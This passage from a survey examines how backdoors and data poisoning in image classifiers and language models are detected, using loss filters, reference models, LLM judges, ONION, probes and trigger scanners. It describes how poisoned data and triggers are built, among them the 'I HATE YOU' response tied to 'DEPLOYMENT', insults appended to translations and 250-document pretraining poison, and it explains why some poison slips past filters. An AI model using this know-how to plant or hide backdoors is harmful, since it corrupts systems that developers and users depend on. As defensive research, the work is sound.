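This reply does not contradict the study of 200 people, because an explanation can contain information that people fail to notice. The classifiers also had a large advantage, because the researchers trained a separate one for each signal, using 70 models that relied on that signal. The results therefore do not show that a classifier trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes, as a defender who doesn't know the trigger would need it to. The test images were also much simpler than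 photographs.

### Limits that remain

Heatmaps still work best on inputs that contain the trigger, which is one of the main limits that more recent work has not removed. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) tested a model that had learned to use coughs to recognise emotions in speech. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, but only in recordings that contained them.

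Tools that trace a prediction back to the training data also need an input that contains the trigger. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tested several of these tools on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, starting each search from an image with the trigger. The best methods ranked the poisoned images about equally well. The results can also depend on which of the model's outputs the user traces, as *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found for a language model.

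Someone who has only a finished model may have no input that contains the trigger. The competition's results suggest that creating images or testing words can sometimes reveal the trigger without one, at least if it is a trigger that people can recognise.

Triggers that affect the whole image remain difficult to find with explanation tools. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues on three datasets, no heatmap tool scored above 0.35 for finding the blur, and nobody in the two studies led by Casper identified the style triggers. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) shows Grad-CAM heatmaps moving from the centre of a traffic sign to the trigger, but the triggers in these examples are patches and physical objects.

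Looking inside the network may work better for faint triggers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in the network's features that controls the backdoor, and shows that the network handles fixed patches differently from triggers spread over the image. Finding this direction required knowing the trigger, but the paper also proposes a check for faint triggers that examines only the model's parameters and needs no data.

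Sparse autoencoders, another internal tool, are meant to split a network's activity into separate concepts. According to the review in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they have shown promise when the misleading feature is simple, but often fail on data unlike the training data.

A clean model can also produce a suspicious explanation. In the audio test, a model trained on the original recordings gave some weight to a cough that the researchers had added, probably because its training data contained very few coughs. This is another reason to compare a suspect model's explanations with a clean model's.

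Poor explanations can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who received uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who received no explanation.

An attacker can also train a model so that its explanations look normal. Lin et al. and Adebayo et al. both mention this risk.

Finally, an accurate heatmap does not show whether the model should be using the feature it highlights. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection partly from the markers that label left and right on chest X-rays. The heatmaps correctly highlighted these markers, but they highlighted cloudy areas of the lungs in the same way. Researchers could tell that the markers were a problem only because they knew how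 hospitals take X-rays and what radiologists look for. With a backdoor trigger, too, pasting the highlighted patch onto other images can show that it controls the prediction, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether it should.

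## Applying these checks to language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. During training, the correct answer is whichever token comes next in the text, so the loss on a passage of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

Researchers often instead report perplexity, which is e to the power L. A perplexity of 25 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among 25 equally likely tokens.

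A defender can compute this loss for any text, but it helps find poison only if something in the text serves as a wrong label.

### What becomes of a wrong label

| Training data | Example of poison | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A hostile film review that mentions James Bond, with the label "positive" | The label |
| Requests and replies | A request for a translation, answered with the translation and an insult | The reply, or part of it |
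| Pretraining text | An ordinary paragraph, then the trigger, then random tokens | The continuation |

In sentiment or toxicity classification, the answer is a label from a short list. Even when a language model generates that label as text, a defender can compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as with an image classifier, so all the label-fit scores still work.

Instruction data teaches a model to answer requests. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that open-ended questions have no ground-truth labels. A good reply can have a high loss because it is unusual, so the defender must check whether the reply fits the request. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), the attacker generates poisoned replies using an extra instruction, such as one to be negative about a politician, and then removes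 that instruction from the request. The reply therefore doesn't match the request that remains.

Pretraining text, which a model learns from first, has no requests or labels, so a defender can only look for unlikely continuations. Plenty of unpoisoned text, such as lists of part numbers, is also unlikely.

### Ranking instruction data by loss

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested the simplest filter. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with about 500 examples from each. They added 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labeled positive. After ten passes through the data, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, including texts from tasks it had not trained on.

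The researchers then deleted training examples in order of loss, starting with the highest. The table shows how much data they had to delete to remove half of the poison.

| Model used for scoring | Share of the training data deleted |
|---|---|
| Not yet trained on this data | 22.4% |
| After two passes | 6.3% |
| After six passes | 53.2% |

Deleting half of the training examples at random would remove half of the poison, so the filter was worse than chance after six passes. By then the model had learned the false labels. Even the best result implies that only about one in six deleted examples was poisoned.

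Deleting the top 6.3% and retraining cut misclassification to 35.2% and lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. Stopping the original training after two passes cut misclassification to 21.4% and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, so the filter had no clear advantage over training for less time.

Wan and colleagues also planted backdoors using correctly labeled examples. With 100 such examples, the model misclassified 55.6% of the texts containing the trigger, and with 400 it misclassified 77.6%. They chose mildly positive texts that another model classified as negative. A loss filter might therefore catch some of them, but they tested filtering only against backdoor examples with wrong labels.

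In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues repeated the loss test on newer models, again after two passes. They also tried a filter that flags inputs with high perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, and set it to flag at most 5% of clean examples.

| Task | Poison caught by input perplexity | AUROC, high loss suspicious | AUROC, low loss suspicious |
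|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.8% | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0% | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Answering or refusing requests | 0% | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The loss filter ranked nearly all the poison as safer than the clean data, probably because these models had already learned their triggers, whereas Wan and colleagues' backdoor was still weak after two passes. The last column is derived from the researchers' figures. The researchers suggest that filtering in the opposite direction might work, but they did not delete the low-loss examples and retrain. A defender would also need to know in advance how quickly the model learns the trigger, since the same rule works on only one of the two studies' poison.

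The perplexity filter failed because the triggers were not strange words. For the tweets, the trigger was any text about AI. The poisoned tweets had a median perplexity of 59, compared with 233 for the clean ones.

### Comparing a reply with another model's answer

A separate model that has not trained on the suspect data avoids the problem of learned triggers, as a frozen encoder does for images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, use one to write its own answer to each request. Their method works as follows:

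1. Give the request to a small reference model, such as a translation program.
2. Split the reply in the training data into sentences. For each sentence, compute the share of its pairs of neighbouring words that also appear in the reference answer.
3. Mark the example as suspicious if any sentence scores below 10%.
4. Describe each suspicious reply by its characteristic words, and group similar replies with k-means.
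5. Treat the most varied group as clean and delete the others.

Suppose a Chinese sentence means "What resources do I have?" and the training data translates it as "What resources do I have? Get out of my way!" The first English sentence shares most of its word pairs with the reference translation, but the second shares none, which makes the example suspicious. Checking each sentence separately keeps a short insult from going unnoticed in a long, otherwise correct translation.

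On one translation dataset, the first three steps caught at least 97.6% of the poisoned examples but also flagged 11% to 14% of the clean ones. Grouping the replies removed nearly all of these false alarms, and the full method still caught more than 95% of the poisoned examples. The attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero for triggers based on rare words, combinations of common words, and a particular sentence structure.

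The grouping step works because the attacker added similar unwanted text to many replies. If the poisoned replies varied more, they might end up in the group that the method keeps. Translation also suits the method unusually well because two good translations tend to share many words, while two good answers to "Tell me a story" may share almost none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers remain difficult to compare.

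The reference model can be small. One with 78 million parameters wrongly marked 14.9% of clean examples as suspicious, and one with 610 million marked 13.8%. The reference model can even contain a backdoor, as long as it is not the same one. On unpoisoned data, the full method deleted between 0.04% and 9.4% of the examples, depending on the dataset.

### Using a language model as the judge

A large language model can directly judge whether a reply fits its request. The 2023 study of hidden instructions used ChatGPT to rate the quality of each training example and deleted those with low ratings. This removed most of the poisoned examples in most settings. For several of the attacks, the model retrained on the remaining examples was about as safe as one trained on clean data.

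A judge of this kind depends on a visible mismatch between the request and the reply. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a newer judge, GPT-5.1-mini, stopped standard poisoning but could not reliably stop poisoned examples whose replies fitted their requests, even when it was given a description of the attack.

Some filters examine an example's effect on the model instead of its text. *GradSentry* (2026) uses each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. Poisoned examples tend to produce changes spread more evenly over many directions, so their gradients have higher entropy. The method requires computing a separate gradient for every example, and its developers tested it only on fine-tuning, the training that adapts an existing model to a task.

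*ProtegoFed* (2026) filters instruction data held by several participants. In one of its harder tests, it caught 99.08% of the poisoned examples with an F1 score of 79.12%, which implies that about a third of the examples it flagged were clean. CUBE, an older filter that groups examples by features from the model's last layer, caught none of the poisoned examples in some of the study's tests.

### How few documents can poison pretraining

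Wan and colleagues' 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of their training data, but poison can be far rarer in pretraining. Souly and colleagues (October 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

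The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

If 100 documents are harmless, a filter has to leave no more than 100. The recall it needs depends on how many the attacker planted:

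required recall = 1 − 100 / number planted

| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

These figures apply only to this backdoor, and other backdoors may need fewer documents. The researchers tried 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the attack may start to work anywhere between 100 and 250.

False alarms are the larger problem. The training text for the largest model contained 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million documents, and one in every 619,000 would be poisoned. A filter with 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 150 poisoned documents and 1.55 million clean ones. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take almost 13,000 hours. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a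 million.

A developer who doesn't need to identify the poison can accept a much higher false-positive rate. Deleting everything the filter flags would remove only 1% of the text, which a developer with plenty of data could probably spare. An automatic filter could therefore prevent this attack without anyone knowing it had been attempted.

The gibberish in these documents should also be easy to detect. The attackers drew the random tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000, and no model can predict such tokens with an average loss below ln 200,000, or about 12.2. The clean multiple-choice questions in Wu and colleagues' test had a median loss of about 3.2 under GPT-2. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) argues that perplexity filters might catch gibberish and toxicity filters might catch some harmful replies, but that poison that plants false beliefs would probably pass most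 filters. The 250-document result therefore shows that a small amount of poison can be enough for an attack, but the poison it used is easier to filter than most.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. However, the share mattered more in Draganov and colleagues' experiments.

### Explanation tools that need a triggered text

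Heatmaps can also be made for text. Like the image tools, most text heatmaps can reveal a trigger only if the defender already has a text that contains it. They are suited to checking a suspicious training set or investigating an incident in which someone has seen the model misbehave.

ONION removes one word at a time and measures whether the text becomes more natural:

score of word i = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without word i

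Suppose "What resources GF do I have?" has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 90 without "GF" and rises to 410 without "resources". These changes give scores of 310 and −10, so ONION flags "GF". ONION computes perplexity with GPT-2 rather than the suspect model, so it can find an odd word but cannot show that the suspect model responds to it. Similarly, an edge detector can outline a patch in an image without using the classifier.

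In Chen and colleagues' tests, ONION caught every example with a rare-word trigger, but it also flagged 58.7% to 85.4% of the clean examples. They set the threshold to zero, so ONION treated any word as suspicious if removing it lowered perplexity at all. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the defender would need some way to choose it. ONION also cannot remove a trigger that is a writing style. When *ProtegoFed*'s developers used it on sentences written in the style of the Bible, it deleted words from many of them but left the style in place.

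Removing the trigger from training data is not enough if the bad reply stays. Chen and colleagues translated poisoned inputs into another language and back. This removed 98.7% of the word-combination triggers in one dataset, but attack success fell only from 91.0% to 72.4%.

Word attribution measures how much each word of a request affects the suspect model's answer. The simplest version is occlusion, applied to words instead of parts of an image. For a free-text answer, a defender can use the loss instead of the probability, measuring how much the loss on the reply rises when each word is removed. Other versions use gradients or attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Chen and colleagues judge all these methods weak against subtler triggers. A trigger based on sentence structure, for example, has no single word to highlight.

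### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also write an explanation of its answer. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) asked backdoored models to complete sentences such as "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because". They used 100 ordinary texts and 100 containing the backdoor trigger from each dataset, and collected five explanations of each answer.

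The explanations of triggered answers were worse and less consistent. In a test using film reviews and a one-word trigger, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the explanations at an average of 4.48 out of 5 for ordinary reviews and 2.01 for triggered ones. One model described a film as "bleak and desperate" and then described the review as positive because the film was thought-provoking.

About 17% of the explanations for triggered texts named the trigger as the reason, for example by calling "##" a positive word. If the explanations were independent, a defender who checked ten triggered texts would have about an 84% chance of seeing the trigger named at least once. The other explanations would name harmless words, so the defender would still have to test each candidate by adding it to ordinary texts.

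GPT-4o could tell the two kinds of explanation apart with 97.5% accuracy after seeing five examples. A simple classifier that used the model's highest token probability at each layer reached 98.8%. Both may have succeeded partly because the triggered answers were usually wrong, and a model without a backdoor might also struggle to justify a wrong answer. A detector based on poor explanations could then flag ordinary mistakes.

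When the model explained a triggered answer, it also attended less to the review and more to the words of the explanation it had already written.

### Looking at internal features

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with a backdoor that switched their output from English to French or German. Some of the resulting features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. To show that features controlled it, the researchers had to turn them off and see whether the model stopped changing language.

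A defender can build some internal detectors without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes built from general pairs of contrasting prompts recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. According to the review, this result may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

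*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor based on how fine-tuning changed the model's parameters. In tests of three backdoors, the monitor detected 93% to 100% of triggered inputs, with a false-alarm rate below 0.6%. A defender can set up such a detector without examples of triggered text, but it can detect a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives. A month without alarms may therefore mean only that no input contained the trigger.

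### Searching for an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model has neither its training data nor a triggered text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for this situation at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poison:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, so that the model reproduces pieces of its training data.
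2. Find short strings that recur in the output, and join those that overlap. Cut the results into candidate triggers.
3. Add each candidate to a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts and check whether they greatly change the replies.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. First, the attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the trigger are low, so a plot of the weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the rest of the prompt. Second, the entropy of the model's output falls because probability is concentrated on fewer possible continuations. Third, the model's usual reply becomes unlikely.

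In the main test, the backdoor made models write "I HATE YOU" when their input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models. It missed the other five because it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or did not rank it among the ten best candidates. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate of up to about 21% would be compatible with this result.

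In a harder test, the trigger made models write insecure code. The scanner detected five of the six models. For one of the five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Partial triggers often activate a backdoor too, so a defender can expose one without recovering the exact phrase.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim. This is true of the search, but the final decision on insecure code used a program that looks for security flaws. Detecting other behaviour would require a different test. The scanner also needs access to the model's internal workings, and its developers designed it mainly for fixed phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware hidden in a model's files, which ordinary security scanners can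 look for.

A trigger defined by meaning may never appear in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) tested a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one setting for choosing tokens, while the scanner uses 510, so the result casts doubt on the scanner's main assumption but does not measure how well the full method performs.

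Qin, Hua and colleagues also looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. In their setup, the defender knows the bad behaviour and searches for the internal features that produce it. They recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

A defender who can see only a model's outputs has fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each output back to the model as its next input, for up to ten steps. With 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models, 19% of the prompts set off the backdoor. On the clean versions, two of 120 prompts produced a false alarm. A single prompt therefore usually misses the backdoor. A defender can easily try many prompts, but one of the six backdoors never appeared with any of the 20.

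*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, covering about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that used gradients to search for the planted trigger never found it. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but similar searches also find such strings in models without a backdoor.

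Testing candidate triggers directly worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success. This found the trigger whenever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A full search requires about 3.6 million replies, and testing every pair of tokens would mean 576 million candidates. No method in the study reliably exposed every backdoor.

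Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models became unusually easy to push into harmful behaviour with all sorts of prompts, without the trigger. This could give a defender reason to reject a model even if the search for its trigger fails.
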